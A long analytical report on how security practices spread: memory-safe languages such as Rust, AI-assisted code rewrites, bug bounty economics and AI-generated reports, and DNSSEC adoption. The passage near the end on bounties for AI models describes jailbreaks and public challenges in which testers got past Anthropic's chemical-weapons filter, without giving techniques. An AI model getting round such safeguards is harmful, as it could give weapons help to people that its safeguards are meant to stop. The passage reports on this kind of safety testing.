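Engineers need time to learn Rust. On Android, Rust's advantage over C++ in code review grew markedly between 2023 and 2024, and Vander Stoep suspects this was because the team had become more experienced. Google had announced support for Rust in Android 12, released in 2021. A year later, about 21% of Android's new native code (C, C++ or Rust) was in Rust (Google, 2022). Rust overtook C++ only in 2025.

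New code also has to work with old code. A C++ function can't automatically pass its data to a Rust function, because the two languages keep track of memory differently. *Memory safety*, from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, lists the need to bridge the two languages as an obvious drawback of adopting a new one. The Rust Foundation's *Rust/C++ Interop Initiative* (2026) was still reporting progress on that problem in September 2026.

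Rewriting old code used to be the most expensive option. Sumner estimates that rewriting Bun by hand would have taken three engineers about a year, during which they could not have fixed bugs or added features. Users would have noticed little difference afterward.

### Two counts of 70%

In February 2019, Microsoft engineers told a security conference that memory errors had accounted for around 70% of the company's security updates over the previous 12 years. Slashdot's *Chromium Project Finds 70% of Its Serious Security Bugs Are Memory Safety* reported in May 2020 that Google had found the same percentage among serious bugs in Chrome. Google's engineers had analysed 912 such bugs fixed since 2015, and about half of the memory errors were use-after-free bugs.

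The match is partly a coincidence, because Microsoft counted every flaw it gave a public catalogue number, while Google counted only flaws it rated high or critical. Both counts also omit undiscovered flaws. Some popular testing tools are especially good at finding memory errors, which could inflate their share.

Microsoft put more weight on how little memory errors' share of its flaws had changed in over a decade, despite code review, training and automated analysis. It concluded that tools and guidance were not preventing these errors. The constant share is weaker evidence than it looks, since it would also have stayed constant if every kind of flaw had become rarer at the same rate. But it shows that memory errors were not becoming easier to avoid than other mistakes, even though Microsoft had worked on them specifically.

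Chromium's developers also had reason to adopt a memory-safe language because their unsafe one kept them from shipping some features. Chrome runs risky code in sandboxes, which are separate processes with few privileges, so that a flaw in one does not expose the whole computer. Each process uses memory, and on Android phones the extra processes caused the system to close other apps and tabs. Under a policy called the Rule of 2, Chrome's code may not handle untrustworthy input, use an unsafe language and run with high privileges all at once. Sometimes a feature needed a sandbox to comply, but the extra process would have used too much memory, so the developers could not ship it. A memory-safe language removed one of the three conditions. Chrome has since replaced its C++ code for reading PNG images, JSON data and web fonts with Rust.

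Counting flaws did not lead every firm to adopt memory-safe languages quickly. Microsoft argued for Rust in 2019 but made it one of its main internal languages only in 2026.

### Android's results from 2019 to 2025

The Android team began prioritising memory-safe languages for new code around 2019. Google (2024) attributes the decision to the rising cost and complexity of managing memory errors. The table shows the results Google has highlighted since then.

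| Year | Memory errors as a share of Android's vulnerabilities | Number of memory errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 76% | 223 |
| 2022 | 36% | 85 |
| 2023 | Lower than in 2022 | Slightly more than in 2022 |
| 2024 | 24% | 36, projected from 27 by September |
| 2025 | Below 20% | Share only |

The number of memory errors fell by more than 80% between 2019 and 2024, so their share didn't fall only because researchers found more flaws of other kinds. Dividing the number of memory errors by their share gives a rough total of 293 flaws in 2019, 236 in 2022 and 150 in 2024. Other flaws therefore rose from about 70 to 151 and then fell to 114. That net increase explains part of the drop in the share.

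Google cautioned in 2022 that correlation does not necessarily mean causation. Over the same period, it had also hardened Android's C and C++ code with safer memory allocation and more automated testing. It argued that these measures could not explain most of the change, because other projects had adopted them without a similar drop. The argument is reasonable, though Google did not name the other projects.

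The figures for 2026 may look different. Android's bulletins used to average about 20 fixes a month, but Arghire (2026), in *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*, reports more than 200 in one month. The two counts may not cover the same components. AI tools have made flaws much easier to find, and if they find many old memory errors, memory errors' share of vulnerabilities could rise even though programmers are adding fewer new ones.

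In Google's comparison of flaw density, Vander Stoep counts one potential memory error in about 5 million lines of Android's Rust code, or 0.2 per million, compared with roughly 1,000 per million historically for C and C++. The potential error was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, a program that reads images, and Google fixed it before release.

The Rust rate is very uncertain because it is based on one event. Standard statistics for rare events put the true rate between about 0.005 and 1.1 per million lines, but even the top of that range is about 900 times lower than the C and C++ figure. Differences between the two bodies of code are a bigger concern. Researchers have had decades to find flaws in Android's C and C++, while most of its Rust is only a few years old. The historical figure also comes partly from components such as media and Bluetooth, which handle a lot of untrusted data. The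 real ratio could be well below 1,000, but these differences would have to be enormous to explain the whole gap.

Vander Stoep also compared the work involved in Rust and C++ changes. Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25% less time in review. Among medium and large changes, engineers had to undo Rust ones about a quarter as often as C++ ones. He compared only Google's Android developers, many of whom write both languages. But the comparison does not separate additions to new components from repairs to old ones, and changing an old C++ component may be riskier in any language. Even so, a firm that used to see safer code as an extra expense now had figures suggesting that it could save engineers' time.

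### Why most of the old code can stay

In 2024 most of Android's code was still in memory-unsafe languages. The number of memory errors fell anyway, because flaws are concentrated in new and recently changed code. Google's explanation is that flaws decay exponentially as people find and fix them:

N(t) = N(0) × e^(−t/L)

In Google's simulation, flaws decay exponentially with an average lifetime of 2.5 years, so five-year-old code has about 7.4 (e^2) times fewer flaws per line than new code.

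Suppose a program contains 1,000 undiscovered memory errors. With L at 2.5 years, they disappear at a rate of 400 a year, so the total stays at 1,000 if programmers keep adding 400 a year. The table compares the effect of writing new code in a memory-safe language with the effect of rewriting old code instead, assuming that memory-safe code contains no memory errors.

| Strategy | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
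|---|---|---|---|
| Keep writing all new code in C++ | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Write half of new code in a memory-safe language | 835 | 651 | 568 |
| Write all new code in a memory-safe language | 670 | 301 | 135 |
| Rewrite half the old code at once, but keep writing new code in C++ | 665 | 849 | 932 |

The expensive rewrite looks best in the first year, but most of its benefit is gone by the fifth because new C++ brings new errors. Google simulated a more gradual change, in which a program doubles in size every six years and moves to memory-safe languages over ten years. In the simulation, the number of memory errors drops even while the amount of unsafe code grows.

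The result depends on the lifetime L. Google also cites a 2022 academic study of open-source software, in which flaw lifetimes imply that five-year-old code has only 3.4 times fewer flaws than new code. L would then be about 4.1 years, and about 294 of the 1,000 errors would remain after five years of writing only safe code.

Both estimates are based only on flaws that somebody found, so old code may be less safe than the formula implies, particularly if attackers get better at searching it. Google's advice to leave most old code alone is a sound way to spend a limited budget, but some old code, such as programs that read files from untrusted sources, may still be worth rewriting.

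### Government guidance and shared funding

In late 2022 the NSA advised organisations to move to memory-safe languages. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has urged software makers to design security in from the start. The Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, has also issued guidance on eliminating memory errors. None of this advice obliges private firms to change programming languages.

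The NSA's guidance came too late to have prompted the earliest adopters. An article carried by Vulners, a vulnerability database, described Google's December 2022 results as coming "hot on the heels of the NSA". By then Android had been moving its new code to memory-safe languages for about three years, and Microsoft had publicly argued for Rust in 2019.

Google (2025) cited recognition by the NSA and CISA when it described using Rust to let Android's Quick Share exchange files with Apple's AirDrop. But Google called Rust "already a cornerstone" of its work on Android, so it probably cited the agencies to justify the choice to others. The agencies' guidance may have mattered more to firms without bug records of their own, or to suppliers hoping for government contracts, but nobody has shown this by comparing such firms before and after the guidance.

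In 2024 Google gave the non-profit Rust Foundation $1 million to help Rust work with code in other languages, and it also developed its own tools for this. ISRG, which runs Let's Encrypt, also works on memory-safe software. When several sponsors pay for one safe version of a widely used component, other firms can adopt it without writing their own. Google's grant came about five years after Android's shift to memory-safe languages, so it is better evidence that an early adopter wanted to lower the cost for others than that funding started the shift.

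### AI-assisted rewrites in 2026

The cost of rewriting old code fell sharply in 2026. In May Sumner moved Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days, using a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model. Up to about 64 copies of the model worked at once, with one writing the Rust version of each file and two others checking for mistakes. The rewrite would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's published prices, or 31 cents per line of Zig. Sumner says his team would never have done it by hand and would have kept fixing memory errors one at a time.

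The new version of Bun fixed 128 bugs that still occurred in the last Zig version. In one test that built the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 MB to 609 MB. Bun also became 2% to 5% faster in most benchmarks.

The port depended on conditions that many firms lack. Bun had a test suite with over a million checks, written in a language independent of Bun's own code, so the same tests could be run on both versions. The port still caused 19 known regressions, most from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner was describing his own employer's product, although other people can run Bun and check the results.

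The compiler did not catch everything either. One piece of new Rust code compiled even though it would have released memory that a C library was still using. A copy of Claude caught the bug during review, before the team merged the code.

GitHub took longer to rewrite a larger program, the software that runs its coding agent. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes moving it to more than 800,000 lines of Rust, a rewrite that "wasn't affordable before agents". *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) puts the time at about 14.5 weeks and the AI bill at about $120,000. Toub led the work, while teammates built the connections to other software and reviewed code, but no human read all of it. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the team divided the port into 128 sets of changes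 and kept releasing new versions throughout.

GitHub's old version was in TypeScript, which is already memory-safe, so the project is evidence that large rewrites have become cheap, but not that this one removed memory errors. GitHub mainly gained speed. In its benchmarks, the new version was three to six times faster when run as a separate process.

The developer of the Ladybird browser kept much more control over a smaller port. Willison (2026) quotes him on using AI to produce about 25,000 lines of Rust for the browser's JavaScript engine in roughly two weeks. He chose what to move and in what order, and required the old and new versions to produce byte-for-byte identical output. He estimated that the work would have taken him several months by hand.

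Microsoft has considered doing this on a far larger scale. A job advertisement described a goal of replacing its roughly one billion lines of C and C++ with Rust by 2030, at a pace of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". The engineer behind it later clarified that it described a research project. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* called it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers could use AI to modernise a multi-million-line program in months. Sumner's port has since exceeded the advertised pace, at about 1.5 million lines a month. The criticism still applies to old business systems with few tests, because nobody can easily tell whether a new version does everything the old one did.

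These ports make rewriting old code a more practical option. A firm that can rewrite a well-tested program for the cost of an engineer or two no longer has to wait for the number of flaws in its old code to decline. It still has to write new code in the memory-safe language, or the errors will return.

### Safer C++, unsafe blocks and logic errors

Some sceptics would rather make C and C++ safe than replace them. Sarnacki (2026), in *Memory Safety Absolutists*, describes Fil-C, a compiler that makes C and C++ programs stop when they access memory they shouldn't. Recompiling an old program is much less work than rewriting it. Fil-C's author regards Rust as unsafe, and some supporters argue that anyone who really cared about memory safety would drop Rust for Fil-C. Sarnacki defends Rust but also hopes Fil-C succeeds.

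Fil-C finds errors only while the program is running, so a mistake that Rust's compiler would have rejected can still crash a customer's server. It also relies partly on garbage collection, in which the program regularly searches for memory it no longer needs. In 2019 Microsoft argued that this overhead was too high for low-level software such as operating systems. Smaller changes to C++ cost less but only help if programmers use them. C++ already had a tool that checks the limits of a buffer, but Microsoft found it hard to get everyone to use it.

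Google spent years using automated testing to find errors in C and C++ code. Google (2024) reported that its free testing service had helped fix over 8,800 flaws in 850 open-source projects. But the company concluded that detection alone was not enough and decided to focus mainly on preventing new flaws.

A second objection is that Rust lets programmers mark code as "unsafe", where they may do things the compiler can't check. Operating systems need such code to control hardware and call C code. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in unsafe blocks, and the share in Bun was similar when Sumner published his account. Vander Stoep replies that most of the compiler's checks still apply inside an unsafe block, and that reviewers know where to look. Android's code for ultra-wideband radio had only two uses of unsafe in 2022, and the extra scrutiny they received helped engineers find and guard against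 another possible error.

The objection became stronger in November 2026. Bae reported in *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* (2026) that a Microsoft team had found memory errors in Rust's standard library, which nearly every Rust program uses. In some cases a program written entirely in safe Rust could trigger them, because the library's unsafe code made mistaken assumptions, such as trusting code supplied by the program's author to behave correctly. The reliability of safe Rust therefore depends on the unsafe code beneath it. In *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (2026), Bae still judges Rust's safety rules worth keeping. The errors were also in one shared library, so a correction can reach every program rebuilt with it.

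The third objection is that Rust does little to prevent logic errors, such as a missing permission check. Android's figures support this, since flaws other than memory errors were more common in 2024 than in 2019. Google replies that memory errors do more damage. They made up 36% of Android's flaws in 2022 but 86% of the critical ones and 89% of those an attacker could exploit remotely. A logic error usually exposes one kind of information, whereas a memory error can let an attacker take over a whole process and use it to attack other processes.

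## Bug bounties: paying outsiders for security flaws

Bug bounties add outsiders' findings to the kind of bug records that led Google and Microsoft to use safer programming languages. They are easy to start, but Apple offered its first bounty almost 21 years after Netscape did, and some organisations had reasons for not paying.

### From Netscape to Apple

In September 1995 Ian Goldberg and David Wagner, graduate students at Berkeley, showed that Netscape's browser chose its encryption keys so predictably that an eavesdropper could guess them. The next month Netscape offered cash for security flaws in the test version of its new browser. Jarrett Ridlinghafer, a support engineer, came up with the idea. By his account, the head of engineering thought it was a waste of resources, but other executives overruled him and provided $50,000.

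| Organisation | Began paying | Position before that | First offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netscape | October 1995 | Head of engineering opposed it | Cash for security flaws in a test version |
| Mozilla | August 2004 | Relied on volunteers | $500 per critical flaw, from donations |
| Google | January 2010 | Thanked reporters by name | $500 to $1,337 per Chrome flaw |
| Facebook | July 2011 | Promised not to sue people who reported responsibly | At least $500 |
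| Microsoft | June 2013 | Said that paying per flaw was not the best way to reward researchers | Up to $100,000 for new ways past Windows' defences |
| US Department of Defense | April 2016 | Gave outsiders no lawful way to test its websites | About $75,000 in total |
| Apple | August 2016 | Reportedly thought governments and criminals would outbid it | Up to $200,000, by invitation only |

Microsoft objected to paying bounties in July 2010, days after Mozilla and Google had raised their top rewards to about $3,000. It argued that money did not motivate every researcher and that it already credited researchers in its security bulletins. By 2013 more researchers were selling their findings to brokers, who seldom bought flaws in unfinished software. Microsoft therefore paid for flaws in the test version of Internet Explorer 11, to get them before brokers became interested.

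More than 1,400 people registered for the Pentagon's trial, and they found 138 valid flaws. The trial cost about $150,000 in all, and Ash Carter, the defence secretary, estimated that an ordinary outside audit would have cost over $1 million.

Oracle resisted bug bounties longer. In 2015 its security chief, Mary Ann Davidson, wrote that Oracle found 87% of its flaws itself and that outside researchers found only 3%. Her argument against bounties is partly circular, since a firm that doesn't pay researchers can expect few reports from them.

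### Brokers, publicity and platforms

Researchers could also sell flaws to brokers such as iDefense and the Zero Day Initiative, which began buying them in the early 2000s and passed them on to the software's makers. Governments bought flaws too, but kept them secret so they could use them. In 2007 the researcher Charlie Miller described selling a Linux flaw to a US government agency for $50,000, at a time when Mozilla paid $500. Two years later Miller, Dino Dai Zovi and Alexander Sotirov announced that they would give vendors "no more free bugs". Google's first bounty followed within a year, though nobody has shown that the campaign caused it.

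Apple's fear of being outbid was well founded. The broker Zerodium offered $1 million for a method of breaking into iPhones in 2015, and days after Apple announced its bounty, another firm offered $500,000 for similar flaws. Apple went ahead anyway. A researcher who sells a flaw legally to the software's maker can claim public credit and be sure that the flaw won't be used in an attack. In the economic model in *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024), each additional dollar's worth of public recognition lets a vendor cut its cash reward for a severe flaw by 50 cents.

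A researcher could also publish the flaw. Since 2014, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other firms' products, has given vendors 90 days to release a fix, and it generally publishes the details after that. A vendor can't easily stop publication, but a bounty gives researchers a reason to wait for the fix.

HackerOne and Bugcrowd, two platforms founded around 2012, lowered the cost of running a programme. They recruit researchers, sort incoming reports and handle payments in many countries. Clients can start with a few invited testers. Alex Rice, who had announced Facebook's HTTPS option in 2011, co-founded HackerOne.

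Bounties benefit a firm whether or not others have them, so adoption doesn't depend on a critical number of firms going first. Other firms' programmes can still matter, because firms compete for researchers. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016), a study of public programmes on HackerOne, found that newly launched programmes draw researchers away from older ones. As more firms offer bounties, a firm that doesn't will probably find it harder to get researchers' attention.

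### How a report becomes a payment

Each programme defines its scope (the products and kinds of flaw it covers) and sets rules for testing. In 2013 Khalil Shreateh, a Palestinian programmer, found a way to post on any Facebook user's page. After Facebook's staff dismissed his report, he demonstrated the flaw by posting on Mark Zuckerberg's page. Facebook fixed the flaw but refused to pay him because he had tested it on other people's accounts without their consent. Strangers raised more than $10,000 for him.

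The rules also give testers some legal protection, because probing someone else's computer without permission is a crime in many countries. A firm can authorise testing of its own systems and promise not to sue, but it can't bind prosecutors or other companies whose systems a tester touches. *The State of Bug Bounty* (2015), an industry report, therefore overstates the protection when it defines a bounty as a reward "without the risk of prosecution". In the United States, the Justice Department told prosecutors in 2022 not to charge people for good-faith security research.

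The next step is triage, in which staff decide which reports are real and how serious they are. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes triage at curl, a free data-transfer tool built into a vast number of devices. Seven experienced maintainers received three or four reports a week and usually replied within an hour. They took from a few hours to several days to assess each report, and only a small fraction of the reports described real vulnerabilities. For those, the team agreed on a severity with the reporter and wrote a first patch.

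Companies usually publish a table of maximum rewards and adjust each payment for the quality of the report and how easily an attacker could use the flaw. If several people report the same flaw, the company usually pays only the first. In the model in *Given Enough Eyeballs*, the reward grows as flaws become harder to find, so a researcher can gain by waiting but risks losing the reward to a rival. The company normally keeps the report private until it has released a fix, and then names the finder.

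### What the rewards buy

The best-known cost comparison is *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013). Over three years Google paid about $580,000 for 501 Chrome flaws, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190 Firefox flaws. Chrome's bounties accounted for 28% of the patched flaws in its security advisories, and Firefox's for 24%.

An engineer costing $150,000 a year, including overheads, would have cost $450,000 over the same three years. To match the bounties' price per flaw, that engineer would have had to find about 390 flaws in Chrome or 150 in Firefox. This comparison favors bounties because it omits the cost of the staff who read the reports. The bounties' price also depends on people accepting low pay. Most recipients had earned only one reward, and bounty work typically paid less than a full-time job.

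Mozilla paid a fixed reward, averaging about $3,000 a flaw. Google offered varied rewards with a high maximum and paid less than half as much per flaw. This suggests that the chance of a large prize attracts people, although the two companies' browsers differ in other ways.

Later studies tested whether paying more uncovers more flaws. Sridhar and Ng (2021) used HackerOne's data from many companies and found that a 10% higher reward brought only about 1% to 2% more valid reports. They concluded that small firms could benefit too, because money was not the main motive for most researchers. Ng worked at HackerOne, which had an interest in that conclusion.

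In July 2024 Google raised its top reward for flaws in its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by Google researchers, compared reports from the 18 months before the increase with those from the six months after.

| Kind of flaw | Number per month, before and after | Average reward, before and after | Rise in reports for each 1% rise in reward |
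|---|---|---|---|
| High or critical severity | 9.9 → 15.3 | $2,292 → $7,558 | 0.24% |
| Exceptionally good reports | 1.5 → 4.7 | $5,064 → $13,017 | 1.34% |

The first row is close to Sridhar and Ng's result. Multiplying the averages shows that Google's monthly spending on severe flaws rose from about $22,600 to $115,900 for 5.45 more flaws a month, or about $17,000 for each additional flaw. Much of the new money therefore went to flaws that researchers would probably have reported anyway. The response was much stronger for exceptional reports, but the margin of error ranges from 0.36% to 5.39%.

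Two Google programmes with unchanged rewards saw no significant rise, which makes it more likely that the higher rewards caused the increase. The increase came from existing researchers who turned to more valuable targets and from a small group of very productive people who joined, while the number of newcomers did not grow. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the productive group may have come from other firms' programmes, in which case part of Google's gain was a loss to those firms.

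### What a bounty cannot do

A bounty buys information about a flaw, but the firm can still leave the flaw unfixed. The contract usually restricts the researcher, who agrees to keep quiet, more than it restricts the firm. A deadline for public disclosure, like Project Zero's, puts more pressure on a slow vendor than a reward does.

A firm can also use a bounty programme to hide a breach. In 2016 two hackers stole data on 57 million Uber users and drivers. Uber paid them $100,000 through its bounty programme, had them sign confidentiality agreements and told neither the public nor the regulator that was already investigating its security. Joe Sullivan, Uber's security chief at the time, had been in charge of security at Facebook when it launched its bounty. In 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing the regulator's investigation.

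Researchers also favour programmes that pay well and have easy-to-find flaws, so a programme may get few reports simply because it is unpopular. Paying for individual flaws does little to remove their cause. After a decade of bounties, most of Chrome's serious bugs were still memory errors.

### AI-written reports in 2025 and 2026

Bounties rely on the effort of writing a report to deter most people who have found nothing. AI removed that barrier. At curl, more than 15% of reports used to describe real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%. According to LWN, a Linux news site, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, asked reporters to declare their use of AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He also tried bans, but banned users could open new accounts, and public shaming, which helped only a little. Curl ended its bounty in January 2026, after paying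 over $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws since 2019.

The false reports then largely disappeared, but the workload grew. Stenberg (2026) reports in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April, submissions were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and the confirmed share was back to 15% or 16%. Almost all the submissions showed signs of AI use. Ending the rewards may have driven away people hoping for easy money, but AI tools also improved. Developers of many other projects, including Firefox, which still had a bounty, told Stenberg they had seen the same trend. Better tools probably explain much of the recovery.

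In October 2026 curl was receiving about ten reports a day (Stenberg, *Daniel's week*, 24 October 2026). Two days later the project began asking people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) hopes that more volunteers will help with repairs, but concedes that attackers get slightly longer to exploit the flaws. He explains in *ignore the slop* (2026) why the project can't simply ignore the reports. No law requires it to fix anything, but its reputation depends on doing so, and some maintainers sell support contracts that promise secure releases.

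Large programmes responded in 2026 by limiting reports or changing what they paid for:

- **Pausing or ending rewards.** The Internet Bug Bounty, which software companies fund to protect shared open-source code, stopped taking submissions in the spring. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts* (2026) notes that 80% of its money had gone to finding flaws and 20% to fixing them. Intel stopped paying in September, according to Antipov (2026), in *ИИ уничтожил Bug Bounty* ("AI has destroyed the bug bounty"). In October Google suspended product reports to its open-source bounty until 2027, saying that most automated submissions were invalid, as Poireault (2026) reports in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*.
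- **Limiting who can report, or how much.** GitHub split its programme into public and private schemes in July (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). In August Apple capped the number of open reports, according to Ticong (2026), in *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*.
- **Changing prices.** Google raised its top Android reward to $1.5 million in the spring and lowered Chrome's rewards. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* reports that it wanted proof that an attack works and, ideally, a suggested fix. By October it had quadrupled Chrome's base rewards for memory errors, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts*.

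Google paid a record $17.1 million in bug bounties in 2025 and expected to pay more in 2026, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026). *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that AI has made suspected flaws easy to find, so programmes have reason to pay mainly for reports that reduce the cost of repair.

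### Finding flaws faster than fixing them

The clearest figures on the repair backlog come from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to find security flaws using its AI models. The table's May figures come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), except in the first row, where they come from VulnCheck. The November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

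| | May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers are patching a larger share of the reported flaws than in May, but the number awaiting a patch has tripled. Most of the suspected flaws have not reached maintainers, because people have to check them first. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 by November and judged 94.2% of them real. Anthropic had sent another 3,225 directly to maintainers without that check.

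VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much more critical. VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September. The ledger is probably out of date, since VulnCheck's own search found 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. VulnCheck's point about duplicates is stronger. Ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 in two months, which suggests that other people are finding many of the same flaws, as attackers could.

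Anthropic's approach can leave maintainers with a lot of checking, as it did at curl. At the project's request, Anthropic scanned its code and on 5 November sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. According to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* for 14 November 2026, the team had by then confirmed five and considered almost all the others ordinary bugs. This is consistent with the 94.2% figure, because the security firms count a bug as real even if the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. Curl had joined the scheme after Anthropic found a high-severity flaw in its code, so the team still expected the scans to be worth the trouble.

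### Bounties for AI models

AI firms also pay for ordinary security flaws in their products, and the rewards have risen quickly. OpenAI's top payment rose from $20,000 in 2023 to $100,000 in 2025, and *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the latest increase. Firms increasingly treat flaws in AI features as security flaws. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* mentions new reward categories for such flaws in Chrome, and its separate AI programme covers attacks that make an assistant take harmful actions, such as unlocking someone's door.

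Firms have been slower to pay for reports of unsafe model behaviour, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help it should refuse. When OpenAI opened its bounty in 2023, it excluded such problems because they are not separate bugs that engineers can fix one by one. Google excluded them from its AI programme in 2025 for a similar reason. This objection is stronger than Microsoft's was in 2010. A software patch usually closes a particular hole, but a model trained to refuse one prompt may still answer a reworded version.

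AI firms have started paying for a narrow class of jailbreaks, often limiting the offer to invited testers, as Apple did with its first bounty. In 2024 Anthropic offered invited testers up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works across many dangerous questions. In February 2025 it let the public attack a filter designed to block questions about chemical weapons. Of 339 participants, four got past all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. That year OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeated its biology safeguards. In March 2026 it opened a public safety bounty that covers attacks on its agents but excludes ordinary jailbreaks.

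AI firms face weaker pressure than software makers did. No broker is known to offer anything like Zerodium's $1 million for a jailbreak of an AI model, and many jailbreaks circulate free online. Researchers' main leverage is therefore the threat to publish, and some programmes remove it. OpenAI's 2025 biology bounty required participants to sign a confidentiality agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and their findings. There is good reason for secrecy when the answers could help someone make a weapon, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the firm fixed the problem.

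Researchers who work outside these programmes can publish, but they may lose their accounts, because AI firms' terms of use generally forbid attempts to get around safeguards. In March 2024 hundreds of researchers and others signed an open letter asking AI firms to protect good-faith safety testing from lawsuits and account bans. Facebook had already promised not to sue good-faith testers when it paid its first bounty.

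## Voluntary schemes that failed, and rules behind those that succeeded

All five practices spread, so their histories alone can't show which triggers were necessary. Several other schemes had skilled engineers and powerful backers, but few firms used them as their designers intended. Governments also contributed more to some of the successes than the word "voluntary" suggests.

### DNSSEC and DANE: each side waited for the other

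To open a website, a browser needs the site's numerical address, which it gets from DNS, the internet's directory of names. In 1990 a researcher reported that attackers could plant false addresses there. DNSSEC, first standardized in January 1997, protects entries with a chain of signatures. The key at the top of the directory signs the key for .com, which signs the key for example.com, which signs the site's address.

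DNSSEC requires domain owners to sign their entries and the operators of resolvers, the servers that look up names for users, to check the signatures. Signatures protect users only if resolvers check them, and operators gain little by checking while most domains are unsigned. The registries that run endings such as .com also had little reason to help. Ozment and Schechter cite an expert who estimated that DNSSEC could double or triple the bandwidth a registry needs and saw "no obvious immediate benefits" for registries.

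HTTPS further reduced the benefit of DNSSEC. *Calling time on DNSSEC?* (2024), published by APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific, points out that an application usually can't tell whether a resolver checked the signatures. The application therefore has to authenticate the site itself. After it does so with a certificate, a false address matters much less.

By 2025, 36% of users relied on resolvers that check signatures, but only 7% of domains were properly signed, according to APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026). A lookup is protected only when the resolver checks signatures and the domain is signed, which APNIC estimated was true of about 1% of lookups in 2024. TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026) found from Cloudflare's data that 9.9% of lookups went to signed domains but only 0.57% were validated all the way to the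 user. The two methods differ, but both show that nearly all lookups were unprotected. Osterweil (2026), in *DNSSEC and Security Workshop*, counted 795,410 more signed delegations in the five months to February 2026, equal to about 0.5% of the names under .com alone.

Subsidies did far less for DNSSEC adoption than Let's Encrypt did for HTTPS. Lewis notes in *Where Did DNSSEC Go Wrong?* (2024) that registries offered financial incentives and that free software was available. But replacing a key still often means coordinating by hand with the company that registered the domain, and a mistake can make the domain unreachable. Several national registries, including those of Switzerland, Sweden and the Czech Republic, have automated this step. The registry for .com, which has 42% of all domains, can't do so without approval from ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names.

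Technical skill doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. CircleID's *DNSSEC Doesn't Need a Better Story* (2026) reports one engineer's check of 905 domains, which found DNSSEC on 34% of non-American government sites, 20% of the largest cloud companies' sites and 3% of sports brands' sites. The author suggests that governments treat signing as routine maintenance. Some governments also have rules about it. The Netherlands, for example, put DNSSEC on the same "comply or explain" list as HTTPS.

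The one recent penalty affects only domains that have adopted DNSSEC. According to Realtime Register's *DigiCert DNSSEC validation update start date postponed to 3 March 2026*, DigiCert has refused since March 2026 to issue certificates for domains with DNSSEC errors, a check that a domain that has never used DNSSEC can't fail.

DANE, a 2012 standard, was meant to make DNSSEC more useful. A website publishes its key, or the certificate authority it uses, in its signed DNS entries. Browsers can then reject a certificate from any other authority, or accept a key that no authority has certified. But Rescorla argues in Educated Guesswork's *DNS Security, Part III* that DANE only added work, because a website that adopted it would still need an ordinary certificate for every browser without it.

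Browser makers had their own reasons for not adopting DANE. ImperialViolet's *Why not DANE in browsers* (2015) describes an experiment in which Chrome looked up a harmless but unusual DNS record, and 4% to 5% of users could not fetch it even though their connections worked. If Chrome ignored failed lookups, an attacker could bypass DANE by blocking them, and if it refused to connect, it would cut off those users. Chrome briefly supported a similar scheme that carried the DNSSEC records inside the certificate. The team removed it because few sites used it and because it conflicted with Certificate Transparency and with the effort to retire short keys.

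DANE did better in email, where mail servers have more reliable access to DNS and a few hosting companies can act for many customers. APNIC's *Whither DANE?* (2019) counted over a million protected domains, whose mail servers belonged to only about 4,500 domains. On the web, nobody was willing to go first and risk a loss. Google took that risk for Certificate Transparency but had little reason to do so for DANE, which served much the same purpose.

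### Key pinning and the risk of locking users out

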